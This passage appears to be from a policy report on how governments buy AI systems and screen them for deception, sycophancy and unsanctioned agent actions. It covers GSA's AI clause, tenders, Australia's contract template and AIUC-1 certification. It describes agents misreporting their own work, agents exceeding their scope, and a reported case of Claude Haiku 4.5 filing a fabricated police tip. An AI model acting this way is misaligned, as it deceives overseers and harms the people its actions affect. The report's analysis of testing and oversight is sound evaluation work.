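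GSA has written its own clause, numbered 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation, which could affect many agencies because they buy through GSA contracts. It released the first draft in March 2026 and a revision in June. The table combines the March text with two law firms' accounts of the changes, Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

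| Subject | March draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and neutrality | The contractor makes "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | The contractor must ensure it |
| Government testing | At any time, with undisclosed benchmarks | The same, but the government must explain the basis for an adverse finding |
| Permitted use | "Any lawful Government purpose" | The purposes and scope of work in the contract |
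| Refusals | The system must not refuse because of a vendor's discretionary policies | No such term |
| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | The same |
| Termination for violating the principles | The contractor pays reasonable shutdown costs | The contractor pays only if it fails to fix the problem after written notice, up to a cap |

The testing right is the most useful provision for screening behavior. It covers bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government", so an agency could use it to test for deception, sycophancy and unsanctioned agent actions. In the March draft, the right applied to the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so an agency could test the finished product, including the vendor's own instructions and tools.

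The March draft also required contractors to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to a new major version for at least 30 days before replacing the old one, and to a new minor version for at least 15 days. An agency could use that time to repeat its tests. If a contractor found that a change had reduced truthfulness or weakened "behavioral constraints", it had seven days to tell the government.

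Both drafts also required a record of agents' work. In the March version, a system that used agentic processes had to summarize the steps between input and output and put that summary in an audit trail, among other places. The summary would help an official reconstruct an unauthorized action only if it was accurate.

### What industry objected to, and what GSA changed

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected. The trade associations made the main arguments on truthfulness and testing in their comments.

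Vendors' first complaint was that no one can guarantee that a model will be truthful. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that all current language models make factual errors. Under the June wording, a contractor could be in breach however carefully it had built its product. The coalition wanted the clause to require commercially reasonable efforts instead.

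The coalition was right that an absolute standard is unworkable, but a duty to make efforts is too weak, because a contractor can try hard and still deliver an agent that misreports one job in ten. GSA could have set a measurable limit instead, such as no more than 2% false reports on a defined set of tasks. Contractors could meet that limit without supplying a perfect agent, and agencies could check compliance.

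The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and ServiceNow, objected to secret tests because contractors can't design products to meet standards they can't see. It wanted widely accepted public benchmarks, advance notice of tests and limits on how often the government could run them. It also said many contractors lack the tools to let the government run automated tests on their products.

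The government could publish the behavior it measures, the scoring rules and some sample tasks. It could keep only the real test tasks secret, since vendors could tune their products to those if they were published.

Many contractors also have little control over the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that large developers sell on standard terms and don't negotiate government requirements with each customer. It suggested that GSA negotiate with the leading developers itself and publish a list of accepted companies. GSA would then be dealing directly with the companies that can change the models, though each contractor's finished product would still need testing.

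GSA issued the final wording about two months after comments closed on August 3. Will reports that the contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and that the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The "reasonable efforts" standard is roughly what vendors had asked for. The final wording also drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and most of the ban on embedding partisan judgments.

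GSA kept the right to run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choice. It also strengthened its power to suspend a model, which it can now do "at any time". This partly makes up for the weaker duty on truthfulness, because an agency that gets a bad test result can stop using the product without first proving that the contractor made too little effort.

GSA also set a cap of 25% of the affected order's value on what a contractor pays to shut down a system after termination for cause. On a $2 million order, the contractor would pay at most $500,000, even if the shutdown cost $700,000.

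The final clause covers agents by name. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* lists chatbots, generative assistants and "agentic" systems among the products the clause covers if the language model is a material feature and handles government data. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours and pass the terms on to subcontractors that work on the model and handle government data.

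The clause is in force but is not yet a permanent regulation. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets the agency depart from its own acquisition regulation before formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19, 2026, but officials could use it earlier or add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in a November 6 update to its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts that many agencies order from. Will reports that the formal rulemaking will include another comment period but has no dates yet.

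### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A buyer can also use its purchasing power to remove a vendor's restrictions. The March draft would have done this by requiring a license for "any lawful Government purpose" and banning refusals based on a vendor's own policies. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Pentagon had already reportedly given Anthropic an ultimatum to allow the use of its model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After the dispute, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

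There is a good democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and voters can remove the politicians in charge. A private company's usage policy has no such authority, and the company can change it whenever it likes. On a practical level, a commander who relies on a system also needs to know that the supplier won't disable a function during an operation over a policy disagreement.

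Anthropic's side can reply that a lawful use may still be dangerous. Legislators wrote many surveillance laws before software could analyze millions of people's records cheaply, so the law may still allow uses that legislators would prohibit if they debated them today. A developer may also know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, which matters a great deal if the model helps to select targets. And a company is normally free to decide what it sells, so if the government dislikes the terms, it can buy from a competitor.

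The two limits raise different issues. Whether a model is reliable enough to control a weapon is partly a technical question. The developer has useful evidence on it, and joint testing could narrow the disagreement. But a benchmark can't settle whether the government should analyze its citizens' data on a large scale, because that question is mainly political.

The order to stop using Anthropic's products also covered agencies that had no part in the dispute, which went further than having the Pentagon choose another supplier. For a vendor, refusing one customer's terms now meant losing every federal customer.

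By September, agencies again had at least one listed way to get Anthropic's models. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reports that a GSA offer of Claude for $1 per user would run until October 31. This suggests the order no longer barred all agencies from buying Claude, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon and Anthropic had agreed on usage limits. It is unclear whether they have settled since.

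GSA removed both the broad license and the ban on refusals from its own clause in June, after criticism from industry. The change doesn't prevent the Pentagon from seeking broader rights in its own contracts.

The dispute was about what a customer may do with a model, not whether the model deceives its users. A model is deceptive if it accepts a task, deliberately does it badly and presents the result as its best work, but not if it openly refuses. A contract that bans refusals should therefore not count as a screen for honesty. But the case does show how much pressure the government can apply when it cares about a contract term, and it could apply the same pressure to a vendor whose product failed a test for false reports.

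### The four questions

The federal rules mention truthfulness, and OMB's optional requests include honesty, so they recognizably cover deception. They don't mention sycophancy. GSA's clause applies to agents, but neither the clause nor OMB's principles specifically prohibit an agent from exceeding its authority.

**Do the rules call for test evidence?** Existing documents can satisfy OMB's minimum. Agencies may request benchmark scores, and the Energy Department can obtain evaluation results from its contractors. GSA's clause goes furthest by letting the government run its own tests, but it doesn't require any agency to do so.

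**Does it allow the buyer to compare vendors?** An agency can compare bidders if it chooses one test and includes the results in its scoring. Otherwise, it receives system cards based on different tests. GSA's right to test begins with the contract, so the results can't help choose the winning bid, although they could inform a decision to renew.

If a model fails to comply, an agency can suspend the product, withhold payment or terminate the contract, depending on the contract's terms. But the rules don't define the point at which a model has failed. To enforce them against a deceptive product, an agency will have to set its own measure of deception and a limit for failure, preferably in the solicitation.

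## Public tenders and model contract clauses

A public tender gives a buyer more control than a questionnaire or a certificate, because the buyer writes the requirements, chooses the scoring and usually drafts the contract. US federal agencies must include truthfulness terms when they buy language models. States, cities and other governments have more freedom to choose their own terms.

In six recent documents, some of these buyers ask for citations, hallucination tests and human override. Contract templates have stronger enforcement terms. An Australian template contains nearly all the terms a buyer would need to hold a vendor to a limit on false reports or unsanctioned actions, but the buyer has to write the limit.

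### What six buyers asked for

Only one of the six documents, the State of Alaska's *myAlaska Mobile Application Enhancement* (2025), is about AI agents. It describes agents that would complete government transactions for residents through the state's mobile app. *Selection of Service Provider for Generative AI Conversational Chatbot and Voice Banking* (2026) is a tender from J&K Bank, an Indian bank that handles government business in Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh.

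San José wants a chatbot platform for 7,000 employees, according to the city's *San José to Release RFP for Generative AI Platform* (2025). HigherGov's *Enterprise Generative AI Chatbot Solution* summarizes that tender, and its *RFQ 26-04261 for AI Assistant and Implementation Partner* summarizes a similar one from Massachusetts. Cupertino's *Cupertino Citywide AI Chatbot Solutions and Services* (2025) covers one citywide chatbot. Oakland's *Request for Information (RFI)* (2025) invites vendors to run free pilots.

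The documents came from web searches that included the words "hallucination" and "human approval", so the sample can't show how common those words are. Most table entries are based on announcements, summaries or a tender's opening scope, so the table leaves out scoring weights. If an entry lists no term on honesty, the full tender may still contain one.

| Buyer | Date | Product | Terms closest to behavior |
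|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Posted September 22, 2025 | Assistant for over 40,000 state employees | Metrics for productivity and service outcomes |
| San José | Posted October 20, 2025 | Chatbot platform for city employees | Central oversight of the data that assistants can reach |
| Cupertino | Issued November 19, 2025 | Citywide chatbot | "Model evaluation and monitoring" |
| Alaska | Issued November 25, 2025 | Agents that complete transactions for residents | User consent, audit trails, tests for hallucination, human override |
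| Oakland | Due December 31, 2025 | 16-week pilots of various AI tools | Agreements on "data rights, security, and equity" |
| J&K Bank | Issued April 30, 2026 | Chatbots for customers and staff | "Consistent and policy-driven responses"; answers with citations |

Alaska came closest to addressing unsanctioned actions. It wanted agents to complete transactions "based on user consent and preferences", with audit trails and a way for people to override and correct them. Consent is the right requirement, but it needs a definition. For example, a resident could ask the agent to renew her driver's license, and it could also change an old address on her retirement account. She consented to the agent using her account, so the audit trail would reveal the problem only if it recorded what she had authorized.

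Alaska also listed "Adversarial testing for misuse, hallucination, etc.", which could miss agents that overstep on ordinary tasks. It set no limit on failures and did not ask vendors to submit test results. It also wanted access to a test environment on request, which is more useful because its own staff could try ordinary tasks there.

Alaska also wanted the agents to learn from their interactions with users, which could make flattery worse if that learning favors answers residents like. The state would need to check accuracy separately.

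Alaska's document is a request for information, an early step in which a buyer asks vendors for ideas and rough costs, so the missing thresholds are not surprising. But the state gave vendors only 13 days to reply and said that only those that replied could bid in a later tender. It therefore limited who could bid before deciding what the agents must not do.

J&K Bank wants its staff chatbot to provide "citation-backed" access to circulars, policies and manuals. Citations are a practical defense against false answers because employees can check the source. A chatbot can still cite a real circular that doesn't support its answer, so the bank would need to check a sample of answers against their sources.

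The bank wants a customer-facing voice agent capable of "personalized, empathetic and proactive conversation". Empathy is reasonable when someone has lost a bank card but riskier when a customer hopes to hear that he qualifies for a loan. An evaluator who judges warmth from a demonstration may prefer the agent that encourages him. The evaluator could also compare each answer with the bank's lending policy.

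Massachusetts wanted high adoption and a way to measure the assistant's effect on productivity, but neither measure would show whether the assistant flatters its users. San José's contract could run for seven years, and employees will build their own assistants on the platform. A test at the tender stage can't cover assistants that don't exist yet or models that the vendor adds later, so the contract would have to provide for new tests.

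Oakland offers the best setting of the six for a behavioral test. Vendors work with city staff for 16 weeks without charge, which is long enough to compare an agent's reports with its logs on real work. The pilot agreements cover data rights, security and equity, and the city could add access to those logs.

### Turning a requirement into points

A requirement affects the choice of vendor only if it changes the scores or rules out a bidder. The DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook* allots up to 75 points to technical criteria and 25 to price. Suppose a city uses the same split and reserves 10 of the technical points for a test for false reports. It gives the cheapest bid all 25 price points and reduces the other bids' price points in proportion.

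A vendor that charges 25% more than the cheapest vendor would get 20 points for price, 5 fewer than the cheapest. If the two tied on everything else, the more expensive vendor would lose by 5 points without the behavioral test. With the test, it would win by 2 if it earned 9 points and the cheapest vendor earned 2.

A deceptive product can still win if deception only lowers its score, because the bidder can make up the 10 points elsewhere. A city that considers some failure rate unacceptable should set a maximum failure rate and reject bidders that exceed it before scoring the rest. J&K Bank's tender already does this with other criteria, and only bidders that meet its eligibility criteria reach the technical evaluation.

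### Australia's contract template

The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* is guidance for Australian government buyers. It has one set of clauses for off-the-shelf products and another for products the seller customizes or builds. The table covers terms for off-the-shelf products.

| Term | What the seller must do | What the buyer would add to screen for behavior |
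|---|---|---|
| Approved model | Use a model that meets the buyer's stated requirements, and get approval before a change that breaks them | A behavioral limit among those requirements |
| Testing | Test for discrimination, bias and harm to people, and follow the buyer's specification | The behavior, named in the specification |
| Acceptance tests (optional) | Meet agreed criteria by a set date, or the buyer may terminate | A maximum failure rate |
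| Logs | Record the system's decisions and outputs, and give the buyer access throughout the contract | Staff or software to compare the logs with the agent's reports |
| Incident notices | Tell the buyer immediately about an AI incident or hazard | Examples, such as an unauthorized payment |
| Circuit breaker | Give the buyer a tool that stops the system immediately | A rule for when staff should use it |
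| Cure plan | On request, explain within five days what caused a problem and how to prevent another | A failed behavioral test as grounds for the request |

One optional trigger for an incident notice could cover unsanctioned actions, though it doesn't mention them explicitly. The seller must notify the buyer if the system behaves in a way that was "not intended or predicted" and this harms its outputs or a service. If an agent cancelled the wrong permits, the seller would have to give notice. Flattery might not require notice, since the seller could argue that it was predictable because researchers have documented sycophancy for years.

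A second weakness is that the seller's duty to look for bias and harm excludes testing outputs that result solely from the buyer's inputs and configurations. If an assistant praises a flawed budget because an official sounded proud of it, the seller could blame the official's prompt. The buyer could close this gap by including such prompts in the acceptance tests.

The template also suggests that buyers could require several outputs for each request, so users can select the one they consider most accurate. This may help an expert who can recognize a mistake, but it does little against sycophancy, because a user who wants to hear that the budget is sound can select the output that agrees.

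In its notes on customized systems, the agency advises buyers to be "as prescriptive as possible" about AI requirements in the specification. This is good advice because most of the template's remedies depend on the specification. If it is vague, the buyer will still have a circuit breaker, full logs and a right to terminate, but will struggle to show that the seller failed to meet the requirements.

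The template builds on the agency's earlier model clauses, according to techpartner.news' *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations*. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* says the drafters of those clauses considered the EU's model clauses and ISO's standards. One optional term requires the seller to run a management system that complies with ISO/IEC 42001. Governments borrow from each other's templates, so both good behavioral clauses and their omission could spread.

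### The EU's model clauses

IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* describes the EU's clauses as a fast-growing source of best practice for private contracts. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a full version for high-risk AI, a lighter version for other systems, and a commentary. "High-risk" is the AI Act's category for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. Buyers of an ordinary office assistant would normally start with the lighter version. According to the OECD's summary, *MCC-AI-Light* (2026), that version covers subjects such as risk management and data governance.

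IAPP reports that the full version largely follows the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include accuracy, human oversight and automatic logs. All three are useful for screening behavior, provided the contract states that accuracy includes the agent's reports about its own work.

Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the March 2025 update "really minor" and complains that the commentary gives little guidance on how to apply the clauses. This matters when screening for behavior because the hard part is choosing the tasks, running the product and deciding how many failures to accept. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carries a disclaimer that it is a working document, not an official position, and that buyers are fully responsible for their use of it.

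The procurement standard IEEE 3119 can help an agency organize the steps of a purchase, but the agency would still have to write the tests for deception, sycophancy and unsanctioned agent actions.

### California's attestations

California chose to ask vendors for statements about themselves. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on March 30, calls public procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments" for shaping markets. It gave two state departments 120 days, until late July, to recommend new certifications for state contracts. Companies would "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards on three subjects:

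- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material
- models that display harmful bias
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting and "human autonomy"

The list is open-ended, so the departments could add deception, sycophancy or unsanctioned actions, but the order mentions none of them. It is unclear whether the departments have published their recommendations.

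An attestation does have some value, because a company that signs a false one takes a legal risk and the state can cite a signed explanation later. Attestations are also cheap, which matters to a state that buys from thousands of suppliers. But attestations about AI behavior may lack test results, since more than half of the GovAI Coalition FactSheets that researchers examined contained no performance results. California could fix this by requiring the vendor to attest to a test result and attach the records.

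The order also calls for recommendations on whether California should suspend contractors or make them ineligible if a court has found that they unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Losing access to the state's contracts is a severe penalty, but few cases of flattery or false reporting will lead to such a ruling.

In September, California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) set deadlines for a system of independent organizations that verify AI developers' safety. Their findings might eventually help buyers, but the order does not set purchasing rules.

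### Rewriting "the system shall be trustworthy"

Suppose a state wants an agent that renews licenses and updates records for residents, and its draft tender says: "The system shall be trustworthy." Every bidder can agree to this, and the state could hardly ever prove a breach. A testable version needs a behavior, a test, a threshold and a remedy:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Behavior | The agent shall not create, change or cancel a record unless the resident asked for that step or the request cannot be completed without it. |
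| Test | Before award, the state will run each bidder's finished product on the same 2,000 undisclosed tasks in a copy of its own systems. The tasks will contain ordinary requests and no attacks. |
| Threshold | The agent may break this rule in no more than 12 tasks. |
| Remedy | The state will reject a bidder that exceeds the limit. After award, it will repeat the test with new tasks whenever the model changes. If the product fails, the state may suspend it and withhold payment. If it fails again after 30 days, the state may terminate the contract. |

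Before the test, the state lists which records each task allows the agent to change. A program then grades the test by comparing the list with the records that changed. In the license example, the list would contain the license record and the payment, so a new address on the retirement account would count as a failure. Nobody has to judge what the agent intended, and the result doesn't depend on what the agent says it did.

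The limit of 12 depends on the failure rate that the state wants to exclude. Suppose it wants no more than a 5% chance of accepting an agent that oversteps in 1% of tasks. With a smaller test of 600 tasks, it could allow only one failure. The chance that such an agent would pass is then:

0.99⁶⁰⁰ + 600 × 0.01 × 0.99⁵⁹⁹ ≈ 0.017

That is 1.7%, and allowing a second failure would raise it to about 6%. But the small test would fail a good agent, one that oversteps in only 0.3% of tasks, more than half the time. With 2,000 tasks and a limit of 12 failures, the worse agent would pass about 4% of the time and the better one about 99%.

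These figures assume the tasks are independent. If 50 of them contain the same trap, an agent that falls for it once may fail all 50, so the state needs varied tasks.

The same structure works for sycophancy, with paired questions like those in the benefit-claims example. The failure rate is the share of correct "no" answers that change to "yes" when the resident adds "I'm sure I qualify".

Precise requirements can leave gaps. The rule above, for example, would not catch an agent that reads a resident's medical file without changing it. A broad duty, such as the Australian template's requirement that the product be fit for its stated purpose, can cover behavior that nobody anticipated. The state should keep both, using the precise rule to choose a vendor and the broad duty to handle unexpected behavior.

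Cost is a more serious objection. A large state can build a copy of its systems and write 2,000 test tasks, but a small city probably can't, and small vendors may decide that bidding isn't worth the trouble. A city could run fewer tasks and reject only products that do very badly. If an agent takes unsanctioned actions in 5% of tasks, a 100-task test has a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. A test of that size would usually identify a bad agent, though it couldn't show which of two good ones is better.

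### The four questions

None of the terms found in the six tenders mentions deception or sycophancy, although most of the tenders have further requirements that could mention them. Alaska's terms on consent and override partly cover unsanctioned actions, and Australia's optional incident trigger covers them more broadly. California's order lists none of the three behaviors among its subjects.

Australia's template has the strongest provisions on test evidence. It requires sellers to test, lets buyers test too and includes optional acceptance tests. The mandatory tests cover discrimination, bias and harm, so a buyer who wants to test for honesty has to add that requirement. California's order calls for vendors to explain their policies and safeguards, which they can do without running their products.

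Tenders work well for comparing vendors because every bidder responds to the same requirements at the same time, and the buyer can give them all the same test. However, the comparison applies only to that purchase. If another state used different tasks and a different limit, neither state could compare its results with the other's.

A buyer can reject a bid, refuse to accept the product or terminate the contract, and Australia's template adds a duty to explain and fix the cause. These consequences are stronger than those of any questionnaire, but they apply to deception, sycophancy or unsanctioned actions only if the buyer has defined what counts as a failure, as the rewritten requirement does.

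## AIUC-1: a certificate that requires tests of AI agents

A city that can't afford to write its own test could ask vendors for a certificate based on someone else's test. AIUC-1 is meant to be such a certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. AIUC-1 certifies a particular agent, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how a vendor manages its AI. Outsiders have to test the agent at least every three months.

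The standard includes deception and unauthorized agent actions, but not sycophancy. Its requirements on agents' actions are fairly specific, while those on deception are vague and don't mention agents that misreport their own work.

### How an agent gets certified

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from the maker of a customer-service agent, sets out the main steps:

1. **Scope.** The vendor chooses an agent, and the parties confirm what the audit and the tests will cover.
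2. **Evidence.** The vendor gathers its policies, legal documents and technical records, and fills any gaps.
3. **Technical tests.** AIUC tests the agent for problems such as hallucinations, unsafe tool use and weakness against attacks. The vendor fixes what the tests reveal before certification, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits vendors against the standard.
4. **Audit.** An outside auditor accredited by AIUC checks the evidence against the requirements and writes a report. AIUC reviews it and issues the certificate.
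5. **Retests.** AIUC repeats its tests at least every three months, and the vendor goes through a new assessment each year.

The auditor mostly checks paperwork and processes. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, for example, offers an "Operational Controls Audit" of a company's governance, policies and controls. Evidence about how the agent behaves comes mainly from AIUC's own tests.

AIUC reviews the standard every quarter, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, and a January 2026 revision added controls for voice agents. The wording discussed below comes from the July 15, 2026 release. Another revision was due in October and may have changed these requirements.

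The accounting-software company BlackLine announced its certificate on November 18 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). *AIUC-1*, an entry in a personal wiki, also lists Fin, the automation company UiPath and the voice company ElevenLabs as certificate holders. None of the four is a leading developer of language models, so their certificates cover finished products, which a model developer's system card leaves out.

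### What the standard requires

The July release contains 51 active requirements, which AIUC reprinted in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Under each requirement, AIUC lists measures that a vendor "should" take and others that it "may" take. Five requirements bear most directly on deception and unsanctioned actions:

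| Requirement | Subject | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| C003 | Harmful outputs, including deception | Filters that detect and block "deceptive information" |
| C010 | The same outputs | Tests by outside experts at least every three months |
| B006 | Actions beyond an agent's intended scope and privileges | Limits on the systems it can reach, and alerts when it tries to reach others |
| D003 | Tool calls that exceed the agent's authority | A list of approved tools, checks before each call, transaction caps and logs |
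| D004 | The same tool calls | Tests by outside experts at least every three months |

### Deception as harmful content

AIUC-1 lists deception last among harmful outputs, after distressed outputs, angry responses, high-risk advice, offensive content and bias. A reader can usually recognize an angry or offensive reply from the words alone, but not a false report. If an agent at a tax firm files 28 returns and reports filing all 30, a filter that checks only the text would miss the false report, as would the output filters in the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix.

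The requirement for outside tests has the same problem. Its only example benchmark is ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups. ToxiGen is useful for testing offensive content and bias, but it can't show that an agent failed to file a tax return. AIUC doesn't define deception or give an example of a deceptive output, so one tester might check whether a chatbot will write a convincing hoax, while another might check whether it lies about a product's price.

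Two other parts of the standard cover some false statements:

- **Hallucinations (D001 and D002).** Vendors should use fact-checking, flag uncertain answers and require citations for factual claims, and outside experts test the results every three months. These measures suit claims about the world. An agent has no article to cite for its claim that it filed a return.
- **Disclosure (E016).** Vendors should tell users when they are dealing with AI, including when a user asks. This addresses one specific deception, an agent that passes itself off as human.

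No requirement specifically covers an agent's reports about its own work. This gap is surprising because, in the same submission, AIUC advised financial institutions not to treat a model's account of its reasoning as authoritative. It instead recommended records of what the agent did, such as its tool calls and their results.

AIUC-1 already calls for logs of all tool calls, so testers could check an agent's reports against the logs. The standard doesn't require this, and it is unclear whether AIUC's testers do it.

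### Unsanctioned actions

The requirement on agent actions (B006) distinguishes an agent's intended scope from its privileges. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, interprets B006 as covering agents that exceed their scope through their own reasoning or a hallucinated tool call, and a separate requirement, B001, as covering manipulation by attackers. On this reading, AIUC-1 covers the cases Zhang and colleagues found in which agents overstepped without being attacked.

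The measures listed under B006 are narrower than the requirement. They restrict which systems the agent can reach and raise an alert when it tries to reach others. They enforce the agent's privileges well but do little about an agent that misuses a system it is supposed to use.

AIUC's hypothetical example of an unauthorized refund shows how its controls, testing and reporting work together. The vendor approves certain payment tools, limits the size or frequency of payments, and logs every call. It may also require a person to approve sensitive payments, though AIUC treats that as supplemental. A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorized actions, access restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. The report records the criteria for passing, what went wrong, how the vendor fixed it and what risk remains. The customer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

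This is much better evidence than a questionnaire, because somebody has run the agent and watched what it did. Its value depends on the scenarios tested. Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to $200, but only within 30 days of purchase. A scenario in which a customer requests $5,000 tests the payment limit. One in which a customer politely requests $150 on day 45 tests whether the agent follows its instructions, because the payment limit wouldn't block that refund. D004 does not specifically require scenarios like the second one.

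An agent can cause trouble without breaking any listed prohibition. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the police. It had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it filled in the tip form and claimed to remember a person near the scene who fitted the suspect's description, although the page didn't describe anyone. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, among other things, but nobody had told it not to submit a form. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached investigators.

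A list of approved tools probably wouldn't have prevented this, because the model needed a web browser for its assignment. A tester checking the listed prohibitions would also have found no violation. The tester could have caught it only by asking whether the person who set the assignment would have agreed to that step.

### Sycophancy and the model underneath

The ban on high-risk advice might cover an assistant that encourages a customer to put his savings into one stock, but not an assistant that praises a weak business plan.

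A buyer could still get sycophancy tested. Requirement C012, on "customer-defined risk", calls for outside experts to test additional high-risk outputs from the vendor's risk taxonomy, its list of what could go wrong. If a hospital persuaded a vendor to add "drops a correct answer when a doctor disagrees" to the list, the quarterly tests should cover it. False reports could be added the same way. Buyers would get more from this than from ISO/IEC 42001 because outside experts would run the tests. But a vendor has little reason to add either risk until a customer asks.

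AIUC-1 also requires vendors to check the companies that supply their models (E006). The checks cover data handling, personal information, security and compliance, so a vendor could complete them without asking whether the model is honest.

AIUC doesn't ask vendors for the model developer's test results on honesty. It could have, since requirements F001 and F002 say vendors should supply the developer's test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

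AIUC has a reasonable argument for concentrating on the finished product. It told the Financial Stability Board that assessing the underlying model cannot establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. Experiments by Qu and colleagues support this, since the same model overstepped far more often in some products than in others. But AIUC's product tests don't clearly cover honesty, so the argument doesn't justify leaving out the developer's honesty results.

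### What a buyer gets to see

According to Fin, a certified company receives a certificate, a badge for its website, and an audit report that includes the test results. The badge and certificate show a buyer only that the agent passed.

The report contains more, but two vendors' reports may be hard to compare. The standard bases the scope and methods of the tests on a risk taxonomy that each vendor adapts to its own product and industry. One agent might face 40 scenarios about refunds, while another might face 15 about medical records. The standard also sets no common limit on failures.

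A buyer should ask how many scenarios covered each behavior, because a large total can include few tests of any one behavior. According to the wiki entry, UiPath's agent faced more than 2,000 risk scenarios. If an agent fails none of 2,000 independent scenarios, a buyer can be 95% confident that its failure rate on similar ones is below about 0.15% (3 divided by 2,000). But if only 60 of those scenarios involve unsanctioned actions, the limit for those actions is 5% (3 divided by 60).

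It should also ask for the results from before the vendor made its fixes, because the final results may look good for every certified vendor. The earlier results show how the agent handled problems nobody had prepared it for.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser also advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

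Retests matter most when the model changes. A vendor that switches models must formally approve the change and run its own tests before deployment. The next outside test could be almost three months away, and until then customers may be using a model that only the vendor has tested.

### How insurance could reward better behavior

AI agent insurance pays for certain losses that an agent causes. Standard business policies increasingly exclude such losses, and insurers have begun to sell separate cover. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Cowbell, a competitor of AIUC, introduced a policy for small and medium-sized businesses on November 10.

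The price of insurance could give vendors a good reason to improve. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, goes further and argues that insurance will change vendors' behavior faster than any framework document, because "an uninsurable agent is an undeployable one". That is too strong, since most companies are free to deploy an agent without special insurance.

For example, if an agent handles 50,000 refund requests a year and wrongly pays 0.4% of them, at an average of $150 each, its 200 wrong refunds cost $30,000. If the vendor cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the loss falls to $7,500. An insurer that bases its premium on expected losses could then charge about $22,500 less per year, so the vendor could justify spending up to that amount each year on the improvement. The insurer also has a reason to measure the error rate accurately, because a wrong estimate costs it money. It is unclear how much AIUC's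 own premiums depend on its test results.

This incentive works best for unsanctioned actions, which often leave a clear record and a known loss. It is weaker for deception. The tax firm will discover the two missing returns when the penalties arrive, but many false reports are never discovered. Sycophancy will rarely lead to a claim. A manager who expands a business after an assistant praises a bad forecast will probably blame the market, and even if he suspects the assistant, he would struggle to prove that its praise caused the loss. Covering a flattering agent therefore adds little to an insurer's costs, so the insurer has no reason to charge more for it.

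### Conflicts of interest

Zeltser regards AIUC-1 as useful evidence but raises three objections to how it works. One is that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. A company could certify a cautious agent that answers questions, leave out a riskier one that issues refunds, and put the badge on every page of its website. AIUC has proposed a definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary and recommends that assessments identify the exact model, tools and permissions they cover, but the July requirements do not define the term.

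**The vendor also chooses its auditor.** Auditors compete for repeat business, and Zeltser warns that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already threatened the credibility of SOC 2 reports. More firms are entering this market. Schellman was the first accredited auditor, and Sensiba (2026) announced its own full accreditation on November 4. A lenient auditor can do only limited damage to the technical tests, because AIUC runs them, but it could do more harm where a requirement depends on documents. Zeltser says documentation alone can satisfy some controls in the safety group, which includes deception.

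Zeltser's most serious objection is that **AIUC has too many roles**. It writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zack Korman, whom Zeltser cites, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. If AIUC fails a vendor, it may lose both a certification client and an insurance customer. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings.

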